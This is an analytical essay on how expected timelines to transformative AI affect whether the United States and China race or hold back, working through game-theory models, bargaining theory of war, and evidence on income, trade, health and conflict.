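# How expected timelines to transformative AI affect whether states race or hold back

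## The choice between racing and restraint, and the time spans that bear on it

Governments that expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become very powerful have to decide whether to race to develop it, hold back, or try to stop a rival from developing it. Most writers on the subject focus on the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI development. Many use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Their arguments involve several different time spans, which public debate tends to lump together as "timelines".

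Suppose two equally strong states both expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people at most mental work, in three years. They would have only those three years to negotiate any treaty and work out how to check compliance, and a state that paused for one year would give up a third of the remaining time. If both states instead expected AGI in thirty years, they would have decades to negotiate, a state that lost a year would have twenty-nine more to catch up, and ordinary AI would bring in money for a generation first. But thirty years is also long enough for one state to pull far ahead, or for a government that signed an agreement to be replaced by one that wants to leave it. Both timelines are plausible. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), experts surveyed in 2023 put even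 odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, while many now expect AGI within a decade.

### What the states are waiting for

Transformative AI is the broadest of the terms in use. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy defined it in 2016, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system would probably qualify if it could do, unaided, all the work of the scientists behind such a transition, or if it could do the tasks that make up most full-time jobs at about the cost of employing people. Sufficiently powerful AI weapons or surveillance would count too. The definition depends only on effects, so a system that dramatically speeds up science could be transformative while lacking many human abilities.

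AGI, by contrast, is defined by ability. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) test whether an AI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult by scoring it on ten groups of abilities taken from human intelligence testing. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and its GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the score does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy. Rendall and his co-authors set a much higher standard, under which AGI performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Two officials who both expect "AGI in three years" may therefore have different things in mind.

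*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defines superintelligence, the stage beyond AGI, as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. It may follow AGI quickly if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, or slowly if they do not. States care about superintelligence largely because it could give them what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a technological and general superiority large enough for complete world domination.

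### What a state can do

Racing means speeding up AI development at the expense of risk reduction. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) trace the case for racing to four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a nation's security depends on who controls it first, and some rival is already racing or is likely to start. The first assumption is about timing, and they note that many people would care less about AGI if it were far away. The best-known statement of the case is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, from his *Situational Awareness* series, which compares the military advantage from superintelligence with that from nuclear weapons.

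A state can also exercise restraint by developing AI more slowly and carefully than it could, or by pausing. It can do this alone and hope that others follow, or by agreement. An agreement needs verification, so that each side can tell whether the other complies, and probably enforcement, so that cheating is penalized. Economic sanctions are the obvious instrument, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few worked-out proposals for enforcement strong enough to work when a state could gain a decisive advantage.

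A state can also act against its rival, through anything from covert sabotage to cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Such action is a preventive attack when a state uses it now to keep a rival from becoming stronger later. Writers on AI sometimes use "preemption" in another sense, to mean that a developer deploys its own system early so that a rival does not deploy first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models states that do this even when they expect to lose by it. In practice the options mix, since a racing state also has reason to slow its competitor.

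### Arrival time, conversion lag and lead

The word "timelines" can refer to three spans of time. Arrival time is the expected time until the first AGI or comparable system. Conversion lag is the time from that first system to its full economic and military effect. The lead is the time by which one state is ahead of its rival.

Each of the three time spans can change while the other two stay the same, as a hypothetical example shows. In the example, it is January 2027 and State 1 is ahead.

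| | State 1 has AGI | State 2 has AGI | State 1's AGI has full effect | Arrival time | Lead | Conversion lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Jan 2030 | Jan 2031 | Jan 2035 | 3 years | 1 year | 5 years |
| Later arrival | Jan 2057 | Jan 2058 | Jan 2062 | 30 years | 1 year | 5 years |
| Shorter lag | Jan 2030 | Jan 2031 | Jul 2030 | 3 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| Smaller lead | Jan 2030 | Apr 2030 | Jan 2035 | 3 years | 3 months | 5 years |

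The advantage from a one-year lead differs greatly between these rows. In the starting case, State 2 has AGI four years before State 1 gets the full benefit of its own system. With the shorter lag, State 1 has the full benefit six months before State 2 has AGI. A government cannot tell which of these situations it is in from a forecast of "three years" alone.

Much of the disagreement about the AI race arises because people are considering different time spans. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) criticises American security circles for picturing a sprint to a single AGI finish line within a few years, and proposes a "diffusion marathon" instead. A government could expect AGI within a few years and still prepare for a marathon if it thought the conversion lag was long. Sceptics of sudden change cited by Rendall and his co-authors similarly argue that brilliant ideas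 still have to pass through procurement and production.

How much a lead matters and how long it can last are disputed. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that American systems are one to two years ahead of China's, and infers from China's calm about this gap that its leaders do not believe in superintelligence. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* grants that a six-month lead might matter greatly if AI rapidly improved itself, but doubts that this will happen while computing power is the bottleneck. An article in Lawfare argues that discoveries are very hard to keep from others. If so, a lead may shrink even when the leader never slows down.

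The time spans are defined separately but may still change together. Self-improving AI could bring superintelligence closer, lengthen the leader's advantage and shorten the lag at the same time. Whether it would do so depends on how the technology behaves, which an early arrival date does not establish.

### The games behind the argument

For each combination of choices, game theorists give each player a payoff, a number for how good the result is for that player. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice, which makes it stable but not necessarily good.

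*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), offers a simple model of the choice to race or hold back. One of two states gets AGI first and receives A. The other receives B, the value of adopting what its rival built. The first-mover advantage is the difference, A − B. At equal speed, each state has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either races, both lose c, which represents the shared danger of misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

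As an illustration, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be one quarter. If both states hold back, each can expect 6, the average of 10 and 2. If only one races, it can expect 8 minus the cost, and the other can expect 4 minus the cost. The table gives State 1's payoff and then State 2's, for a low cost and a higher one.

| | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1: State 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
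| Cost of 1: State 1 races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |
| Cost of 3: State 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Cost of 3: State 1 races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

When the cost is 1, State 1 does better by racing whatever State 2 does. It gets 7 rather than 6 if State 2 holds back, and 5 rather than 3 if State 2 races. The same is true for State 2, so both race and get 5, although each would get 6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 3, State 1 does better by holding back if State 2 holds back (6 rather than 5), and by racing if State 2 races (3 rather than 1). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both stable, which makes this a coordination game. The game changes from one type to the other when the cost, c, equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 with these numbers.

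In the coordination game, each state has to guess whether its rival will hold back. Racing always improves a state's odds by an amount worth 2, but it adds the loss of 3 only if the rival is holding back, because a racing rival has already brought that loss on both. A state should therefore hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above two in three. If the loss were 10, any chance above one in five would be enough. The more a state fears catastrophe, the less it needs to trust its rival in order to hold back, but it always needs some trust.

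Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a more hopeful conclusion. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and being left behind 0. They then cut mutual racing to 1, because racing adds so many risks. This doesn't change either side's best choice, since 1 is still more than 0. Next they cut racing alone to 3, because arriving first may not bring dominance, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly correct, but racing now ties with restraint if the rival holds back and beats it if the rival races, so a state with the slightest doubt about its rival would still race. This problem comes from the ranking of the payoffs, which is all that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to consider. Their case therefore depends on their further claim that one state's restraint, backed by deterrence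 and verified agreements, makes the other less likely to race.

Both models treat the two states as equals. In a preprint, Roussel and colleagues give one state a lead and assume that a racing state runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Their model can produce a forced race, a coordination game and two other patterns. If the catastrophe is bad enough, each state prefers to pause even while the other races. The RAND model cannot produce this result, because in it a state that holds back alone prevents nothing. If the catastrophe seems less severe, the leader may pause while the state behind takes the opportunity to race.

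The analysis so far treats the choice as made once, but governments revisit their AI policy repeatedly. In a repeated game, each state can base its next choice on the rival's last one. The harshest such rule, the "grim trigger", is to hold back until the rival races and then to race for good. This threat fails if both sides know that a prisoner's dilemma will end after ten rounds. Nobody can punish racing in the tenth round, so both race then. Racing in the ninth round therefore can't make the tenth any worse, so both race in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Without a known last round, restraint can survive if both states value the future enough. AGI complicates this because its arrival ends the game at a date nobody knows, and Abraham and colleagues build a second version of their model around this unknown end date.

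Discounting expresses how much a state values the future. At 5 per cent a year, an AGI prize of 100 is worth about 86 today if it comes in three years and 23 if it comes in thirty. A catastrophe that comes with AGI shrinks by the same factor, so discounting the two does not by itself make a distant AGI less worth racing for. A longer wait does increase the relative importance of interim returns, the earnings from ordinary AI progress before AGI arrives. An income of 1 a year is worth 2.7 today over three years and 15.4 over thirty, which is about 3 per cent of the prize's present value in the first case and two thirds in the second. Whether this favours restraint depends on whether the careful or the hasty developer earns more before AGI arrives.

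### Two open questions

Does a longer wait favour restraint? And do the expected benefits of AI lower the payoff to conflict?

A longer wait gives states more time to build verification and learn how a rival behaves, but also more time to catch up, cheat secretly or lose interest. Rendall and his co-authors point out that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That would make them careless about losing control of AI, but also less inclined to attack a rival over it. A short wait makes policymakers pay more attention, but they could focus on either the shared danger or the rival.

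Some hope that the growth AI brings will ease tensions and make scarcity less of a reason to fight. But there is an old worry, which Rendall and his co-authors trace back to Thucydides, that uneven growth shifts the balance of power and so leads to war. The RAND model shows how the hope can fail even when both states gain. If both prizes in the example double, to 20 for the state that finishes first and 4 for the state that finishes second, each state is better off under mutual restraint than before. But the gap between the prizes also doubles, so the improvement in a state's odds from racing is now worth 4. This exceeds the cost of 3 that had made restraint stable, so restraint is no longer stable unless the catastrophe also weighs more heavily on states that have more to lose.

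## Whether gains in wealth and health make war less worthwhile

In the RAND model, doubling both prizes gave each state more reason to race. Going to war is a separate decision. Many people hope that states with so much to gain from AI would see that fighting is foolish. That depends on how much of the gain a war would destroy and whether their dispute is over things that growth can produce.

### Why a larger prize does not by itself bring peace

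War uses up lives, money and goods, so two states that fight end up with less between them than if they had agreed on the same outcome beforehand. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why rational governments would fail to reach such an agreement.

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking all of it, and the fighting costs each side 10 whoever wins. War is worth 40 to each (half of 100, minus 10), so both prefer any peaceful division that gives State 1 between 40 and 60. Fearon calls this set of divisions the bargaining range. If State 1 would win with probability p, and war costs the two sides c₁ and c₂ as fractions of the prize, the range runs from p − c₁ to p + c₂, so its width is c₁ + c₂.

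Now suppose that AI makes the prize five times larger. The result depends on what happens to the cost of war.

| | Value of war to each side | State 1's share in deals that beat war for both | The same as a percentage of the prize | No deal possible if each side puts its own chance of winning above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize of 100, war costs each side 10 | 40 | 40 to 60 | 40 to 60 | 60% |
| Prize of 500, war costs each side 50 | 200 | 200 to 300 | 40 to 60 | 60% |
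| Prize of 500, war costs each side 10 | 240 | 240 to 260 | 48 to 52 | 52% |
| Prize of 500, war destroys half of it | 125 | 125 to 375 | 25 to 75 | no such level |

If the costs of war grow in proportion to the prize, the bargaining range stays the same share of the prize. If only the prize grows, the range shrinks from a fifth of the prize to a twenty-fifth. This is why Fearon measures costs relative to the stakes. Two states with little to win from each other face a high relative cost even if neither expects much damage. Growth widens the range as a share of the prize only if war would destroy much of the new wealth.

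A wide range matters because governments misjudge their chances. In Fearon's account, leaders know more than their rivals do about their own forces and willingness to fight, and they have reason to exaggerate both to get a better deal. The last column of the table shows how optimistic both governments can be before no deal satisfies them both. With a prize of 500 and costs of 10, no division would satisfy two governments that each put their chances at 53 per cent. If war destroys half the prize, even two governments that are each certain of victory would each demand only 250, so an equal split would just satisfy them.

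Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin landed heads. A wider bargaining range should therefore make war less frequent but not rule it out.

Bargaining can also fail when two states see a deal that both prefer to war but do not make it, because one of them would later have reason to break it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and it is worst when power is shifting between the two sides. He also sets aside wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Both points limit how much growth can promote peace, since wealth does not make promises binding and may not reach the people who decide whether to fight.

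### How much of the gain a war would destroy

Much of the income from AI depends on things that war would interrupt. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines and materials from several other countries. Data centres need steady power and regular replacement of hardware. A state that won a war over Taiwan might capture the factories and still be unable to run them. This situation resembles the last row of the table and is the best economic reason to think that AI could discourage a war between great powers.

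The argument applies less well to a finished AI model, which is a set of files. A state that copied the files would need its own chips to run the model, but it would not need the rest of its rival's economy intact. Theft and sabotage may therefore remain attractive even where conquest is not. The pacifying effect also disappears for a state that has built a complete supply chain at home.

AI could also change how destructive war is. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a scenario in which AI takes over research and compresses a century of technological progress into a decade. They also expect an industrial boom, which could enlarge nuclear arsenals. The destructive power of the world's explosives has jumped before, rising ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s. In the bargaining model, greater destruction widens the range of settlements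 that both sides prefer to war and gives them more reason to settle.

But some of the same technology would make war less dangerous for the side that uses it. A country with drone armies would lose fewer soldiers. Working missile defences would let a state attack with less fear of retaliation. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that a dictator with loyal automated forces would no longer depend on supporters who can abandon him, so fewer people would be in a position to refuse to fight. They expect the yearly risk of global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years.

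Trade is a further cost of war, since fighting usually ends it. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that the amount of trade today tells us little about whether this cost will restrain a state. Leaders compare war with the future they expect, so what matters is how much trade they think they would otherwise have. Imagine a state that earns 10 a year from trade with its rival and could gain 60 from a war, after subtracting all costs except lost trade. If it expects the trade to last twenty years, war would cost it 200 in lost earnings, and it has good reason to keep the peace. If it expects the rival to cut it off in two years, war would cost it only 20, and fighting looks profitable. Present trade is identical in both cases. (The example ignores discounting.)

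Japan in 1941 is the usual example. It depended heavily on American oil, and that dependence restrained it only while it expected the oil to keep coming. The United States cut off the supply that summer, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

On this theory, export controls weaken one of China's reasons to avoid war, a drawback their supporters may overlook. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, with varying strictness, since October 2022. A Chinese government that expected to regain access to the chips would have a reason to avoid a war that would stop their production. If it expected to be shut out for good, it would lose less from such a war, although it would still lose its other trade. The controls may still be justified on other grounds, such as keeping a military lead.

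### The argument from abundance

Another argument starts from how much people would have, whatever the effect on trade. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2024) imagines AI increasing the world's resources a thousandfold. (He had made the case in a 2018 talk of the same name.) The title refers to Pareto improvements, changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off. Drexler accepts that when two sides divide a fixed total, one side's gain is the other's loss, but he argues that this contest matters much less when half of the new total would already make each side enormously rich.

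The argument relies on diminishing returns: each extra unit of wealth adds less satisfaction than the one before. Drexler uses a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. Suppose two states start with 50 each. If the total grows by half, to 150, an equal split raises each state's satisfaction by 0.41, while a state that took 90 per cent would gain 0.99, more than twice as much. If the total grows a thousandfold, an equal split adds 6.91 and taking 90 per cent adds 7.50, which is less than a tenth more.

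The extra satisfaction from taking the larger share, however, is 0.59 in both cases. On a logarithmic scale, growth makes this benefit smaller relative to the whole gain but not in absolute terms. Drexler admits this difficulty in a footnote and answers that people judge outcomes relative to their current position. Someone living on $100,000 a year, he says, would care far more about reaching $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million. He adds that the reasoning requires something close to a single decision about the whole expansion. Governments that faced a series of smaller decisions, each about the next few years of growth, would be tempted by the larger share every time.

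A grab can fail, so whether it is worthwhile depends on its chance of success as well as the size of the extra gain. Suppose a failed attempt to take 90 per cent starts a conflict that wipes out all the growth and leaves both states with 50. The attempt is then worth making if its chance of success is above 41 per cent when the total would have grown by half, or above 92 per cent when it would have grown a thousandfold. Now suppose the growth happens anyway, and a failed grab only leaves the state that attempted it with 10 per cent of the total. The chance of success then has to be above 73 per cent, however much the total grows. Abundance therefore gives a state a reason to hold back only if a failed grab would endanger that abundance, which is the same condition the bargaining model gave. Drexler's case thus depends more on his remark that conflict could bring global destruction than on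 the thousandfold growth.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that abundance could strongly encourage cooperation if decision-makers know what is coming, since a smaller share of a safely achieved boom could be worth more than what a state could expect from trying to win everything. They describe a deal that the United States and China could make in advance, in which whoever reaches superintelligence first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both should like this, because a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources is worth more to a cautious state than a one-in-five chance of controlling all of them. But the winner would have no reason to share once it had won, so each side would need a way to bind the other while the outcome is still unknown.

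Their other argument is that as people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Suppose a person's wellbeing is 5 − 1/income and death counts as zero. At an income of 1, wellbeing is 4, and doubling the income would raise it to 4.5. The person would accept a risk of death of up to 11 per cent for that doubling. At an income of 10, wellbeing is 4.9 and doubling the income raises it only to 4.95, so the largest acceptable risk is about 1 per cent. The formula assumes somewhat more aversion to risk than the American government's guidance on cost-benefit analysis does, but any strong aversion gives the same pattern. *The puzzle of war*, an explainer on Fearon's model, also lists the higher value people now place on life as one reason large wars between states have become rarer.

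This effect depends on timing, because people become more careful once they are rich, or at least once they believe they soon will be. A government that expects AGI in three years has to make its main decisions while most of its citizens are about as rich as they are today. If AGI takes thirty years and ordinary AI raises incomes in the meantime, the public will have more to lose when the final stage arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly say that society would behave more cautiously if it could capture more of the wealth before AI poses catastrophic risks.

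### Prizes that growth cannot multiply

Growth cannot produce a second Taiwan or make two countries both the world's leading power. Drexler partly concedes this. He thinks a vast increase in wealth would soften competition for status, because large differences in wealth are easier to bear when everyone lives well, but he calls the desire for power over others "problematic". Tyssedal is more sceptical, and in *The Mirage of Abundance* denies that AI can end scarcity at all. An online essay, *A conversation I've heard never*, makes the point through an imagined exchange in which the winners of the AI boom buy the cabin of someone who had hoped to live apart from the boom.

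Suppose that, in the formula for wellbeing, a disputed territory adds 0.1 at any level of income. A person with an income of 1 would accept a risk of death of up to 2.4 per cent to get it. At an income of 10, the figure is 2 per cent. Becoming ten times richer makes the person about eleven times less willing to risk death for more wealth, but hardly changes the risk worth taking for territory. The share of income the person would pay for the territory rises from 9 per cent to half. If leaders' preferences resemble these, growth will reduce conflict over money but leave conflict over land and rank almost unchanged.

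Growth could even make such disputes harder to settle. Fearon doubts that many issues are truly impossible to divide, since states can add money or concessions on other matters until both sides are satisfied. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. But Fearon observes that nationalism has made land harder to trade than it was when princes owned it, and very rich states would have less use for the money. Powell (2006) contends that room for a deal remains even when an issue cannot be divided, and blames war on commitment problems instead. States could in principle avoid the fighting by drawing lots with the same odds as a war, but the loser could still refuse to hand over the prize.

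Some resources may also become more worth seizing as the economy grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that covering 2 per cent of the oceans with solar panels would take about 20 billion tons of copper, roughly three times all known and suspected deposits. They expect better mining of poorer ores to fill the gap, and judging by past experience with minerals, they are probably right. They worry more about space. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so the first country to build industry beyond the Earth could turn a temporary technological lead into an enormous material advantage.

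In that scenario the leading country would dominate the others without fighting them or making them poorer. This is an example of the relative gains problem in international relations. Realists such as Kenneth Waltz and Joseph Grieco argued that states care about who gains more from cooperation, because the state that gains more can later use its advantage to threaten the other. If AI takes State 1 from 100 to 1,000 and State 2 from 100 to 500, State 2 becomes five times richer but goes from being as rich as State 1 to half as rich. That may alarm its generals, even though its citizens are better off. How alarmed they should be depends on whether the extra wealth can become usable force and whether a smaller state can still defend itself. Drexler believes a smaller state could, and that defences can be made stable despite unequal resources, but he leaves showing this to further work.

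### Evidence from Colombia

The most careful evidence on whether income reduces or increases violence comes from civil wars. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas 2008) studied about 900 municipalities in Colombia from 1988 to 2005, where left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government were at war. World coffee and oil prices moved for reasons that had little to do with Colombian violence, so Dube and Vargas could compare how attacks changed as prices moved in places that produced much of a commodity and places that produced little.

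Higher income could affect the appeal of fighting in two opposite ways. Higher wages could make fighting less attractive because a recruit gives up more by leaving his job, which is called the opportunity cost effect. Higher income that armed groups can steal could make fighting more attractive, which is called the rapacity effect.

Both effects appeared. Coffee takes a lot of labour to grow, and when its price fell by 68 per cent between 1997 and 2003, wages fell in the coffee regions. The average coffee municipality had 4 per cent more guerrilla attacks, 7 per cent more paramilitary attacks and 6 per cent more casualties than it would have had without coffee. Oil employs few people but brings in revenue for local governments. When its price rose by 137 per cent between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks rose by an additional 13 per cent in the average oil-producing municipality and 27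 per cent in the average municipality with an oil pipeline. These figures come from a draft, but the published article, *Commodity price shocks and civil conflict* (2013), reports effects in the same directions and finds the same pattern in six other agricultural and natural resource sectors.

Dube and Vargas also checked other explanations. Satellite images showed no shift in the coffee regions from coffee to coca, the raw material of cocaine. The government had not withdrawn its forces either, since its own attacks increased. Studies that compare whole countries give less consistent results. Falling prices for farm goods seem to cause civil wars, while the effect of oil and mineral prices is harder to detect.

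AI wealth could resemble either coffee or oil. If AI makes ordinary workers more productive and raises their pay, it should work like coffee. If it replaces workers and the income goes to whoever owns the data centres, it should work more like oil, lowering wages and creating a concentrated source of revenue to fight over. An important difference is that armed groups in Colombia could drill into a pipeline and sell the oil, whereas a data centre is of little use to anyone without power, spare parts and skilled staff.

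For war between states, the evidence supports the general idea that the form of wealth matters as well as the amount, but the percentages do not transfer. In Colombia, higher wages influenced individual farmhands who were deciding whether to join an armed group. States can conscript soldiers or pay them from taxes, and with autonomous weapons they may need fewer of them. A state that fights gives up mostly trade and growth, and its leaders may not feel that loss as directly as a farmhand feels the loss of a wage. Nuclear weapons would also make a great-power war far more destructive than anything in the Colombian data.

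### Evidence from wars between states

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) for the claim that rising incomes make war less likely. Gartzke looked at pairs of countries year by year in the decades after the Second World War and recorded which pairs had military disputes. Economic development, open financial markets and similar foreign policy interests were each associated with fewer disputes. Once he accounted for these, whether both countries were democracies no longer made much difference.

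One of his explanations fits Fearon's model closely. When a country has open capital markets, a leader who threatens war frightens investors. Because the leader loses something by making the threat, a rival has more reason to believe it, and the two sides can find a deal without testing each other in battle.

Gartzke found that richer neighbours fought each other less, probably because conquered land adds little to a modern economy. But development made conflict more likely between countries that do not share a border, which include the United States and China, because rich states can afford to send forces far away. Allan Dafoe showed in 2011 that the part of the study that attributed the peace between democracies to other factors depended on which countries and years were in the sample, and on how Gartzke handled time and region. His criticism doesn't settle whether financial ties reduce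 conflict, but it is a reason not to put much weight on any single regression of this kind.

The First World War is the standard objection to this optimism. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were among each other's largest trading partners and Norman Angell had argued a few years earlier, in *The Great Illusion*, that conquest no longer paid. Scholars draw different lessons from this. Copeland emphasises that German leaders expected Russia to grow and thought other empires might close their markets. On that reading, they expected trade to fall from its high level. Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu argue that economic ties did help keep the peace where they were strong. The closely connected powers had settled several earlier crises, and the war began between Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, whose economies had much weaker links, before alliances drew in the rest.

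Scholars don't even agree on whether anyone wanted the First World War. Fearon notes that it is sometimes given as an example of a war that nobody wanted, while historians who follow Fritz Fischer hold that Germany wanted it. Because this single case fits so many theories, it can't confirm any of them. If Gartzke and Lupu are right, though, strong economic ties between the United States and China might not stop a war that began with a third party.

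### Gains in health

Much of what improves health is knowledge, which spreads. Once a laboratory publishes how a drug works, chemists elsewhere can make it. If a programme eradicates a disease, every country is free of it, including those that paid nothing. Other gains are easier to withhold. A treatment that an AI system designs for each patient requires access to the system, and a scarce vaccine goes first to whoever controls the factory. In spring 2021, India, one of the world's largest vaccine makers, stopped most COVID-19 vaccine exports while its own epidemic was at its worst.

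Health gains reduce the incentive to race if they spread to other states, but increase it if the winner can withhold them, because winning is then worth more. In the RAND example, the first state to reach AGI received 10 and the second received 2, and mutual restraint was stable if the shared cost of racing was above 2. If medical knowledge worth 4 also reaches the second state, that state receives 6. The first-mover advantage then falls from 8 to 4, and restraint is stable if the shared cost is above 1.

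Gains in health should restrain states from war most when the gains are still to come and depend on peace, and when leaders believe in them. If researchers expect to find a cure in ten years, and a war would wreck the laboratories and data centres they need, states have a reason to avoid war. A cure that doctors everywhere already use gives no such reason, because it would survive a war. Leaders who want the benefits within their own lifetimes may also become impatient, which could affect how fast they deploy AI as much as whether they fight.

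There is little direct evidence that leaders weigh future medical gains when making decisions about war. In September 2025, an open microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussing organ transplants and the chance of living to 150, but nothing suggests that either would give up a strategic aim for a longer life.

Rivals can cooperate on health without becoming less hostile. The Soviet Union proposed the worldwide eradication of smallpox in 1958 and supplied much of the vaccine, the United States contributed money and expertise, and the World Health Organization declared success in 1980. Both countries kept building nuclear weapons during this period. According to Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, his country was also producing smallpox as a weapon. In El Salvador, the government and the guerrillas stopped fighting on three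 days in 1985 so that health workers could vaccinate children, but the civil war lasted until 1992.

Better health can also increase conflict. In *Population and Conflict*, Acemoglu, Fergusson and Johnson (2020) studied the drugs and disease control that spread around the world from the 1940s. Countries that had suffered most from infectious disease saw the largest rises in life expectancy and population. They also had larger increases in social conflict over the next forty years, probably because more people were competing for land and other resources that had not grown as fast. Rich countries with low birth rates would probably not see the same effect, and strong economic growth might prevent it elsewhere. Still, this period is the closest thing to a historical test of how a sudden worldwide improvement in health affects conflict.

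## How the yearly chance of arrival changes the incentive to cooperate

States that don't want to fight each other may still race. In the simple RAND model, each state chooses once whether to race and then AGI arrives, so time doesn't affect the decision. Abraham and colleagues also built a version in which states keep choosing while they wait for AGI, which could arrive in any round. In that version, a longer wait can make restraint easier or harder, depending largely on whether a state earns more from ordinary AI by being careful or by hurrying.

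### Payoffs when AGI arrives

When transformative AI arrives, the payoffs are the same as in the single-choice game. The first state gets A, the second gets B, and both lose c if either races. Racing alone adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a state's expected payoff before subtracting c, where x is a careful state's chance of beating a racing rival. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c, and a coordination game if it is smaller.

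The examples below use the illustrative values A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, so the gain from racing alone is 0.2 × 80, or 16. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate any of these quantities. The loss c is an average over good and bad outcomes, so a loss of 10 could stand for a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe as large as the prize, or a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe ten times larger.

| A state's expected payoff from AGI | Shared loss of 10 | Shared loss of 20 |
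|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 66 | 56 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 34 | 24 |
| Both race | 50 | 40 |

When the loss is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and a state gains 6 by racing if its rival holds back. When the loss is 20, the game is a coordination game, and racing against a rival that holds back leaves the state worse off by 4.

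### Adding the wait

In the repeated version, p is the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Abraham and colleagues leave the length of a round open, but a year is a convenient choice. The expected wait is 1/(1 − p) rounds, so if p is 0.9, AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving each year and the expected wait is ten years.

Forecasters usually give a date by which they think the odds of arrival are even. The wait until that date can differ greatly from the expected wait, which is an average. In the 2023 expert survey, the date with even odds was 2047, which is 21 years from 2026. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, that implies a chance of about 3 per cent a year and an expected wait of 31 years.

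Until AGI arrives, both states earn yearly returns from ordinary AI. Each earns C if both hold back and D if both race. If only one races, it earns F and the other earns E.

Suppose for now that each state picks a strategy and keeps to it. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives this year and the state receives its AGI payoff, u. With probability p, AGI does not arrive, and the state receives a year's interim return, v, and faces the same situation the next year. The value of the whole game to the state, q, is therefore (1 − p)u + p(v + q), which simplifies to q = u + v × p/(1 − p). The fraction p/(1 − p) is the expected number of years without AGI, which is one less than the expected wait because the wait includes the year AGI arrives. For example, if a state under mutual restraint expects to wait ten years, earns 5 a year and has an AGI payoff of 60, it can expect 45 from the nine years before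 AGI and 60 from AGI itself.

Mutual restraint is stable if neither state would gain by racing alone, which requires

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

The expression in square brackets is the net gain from racing once AGI arrives. Multiplying it by (1 − p)/p spreads it over the expected years of waiting. The right-hand side is the extra income a state earns each year by holding back alongside its rival instead of racing alone.

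| Shared loss (c) | Yearly income from restraint compared with racing alone (C − F) | When mutual restraint is stable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 more | If the expected wait is above 7 years |
| 10 | 1 less | Never |
| 20 | 1 more | Always |
| 20 | 1 less | If the expected wait is below 5 years |

In the top row, racing brings a net gain of 6 when AGI arrives but a loss of 1 each year until then, so six years without AGI cancel the gain. In the bottom row, racing brings a loss of 4 when AGI arrives but an extra gain of 1 each year until then. A state that expects more than four years without AGI therefore gains more from racing than it loses from the added danger.

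Two governments that expect AGI in three years would therefore race in the top row and could hold back in the bottom row. If they expected it in thirty years, they could hold back in the top row and would race in the bottom row. Abraham and colleagues list a high p among the conditions that make cooperation easier, because interim returns then matter more. But a high p helps only if restraint also earns more than racing before AGI arrives, which they list as a separate condition. If racing earns more, a long wait makes cooperation harder.

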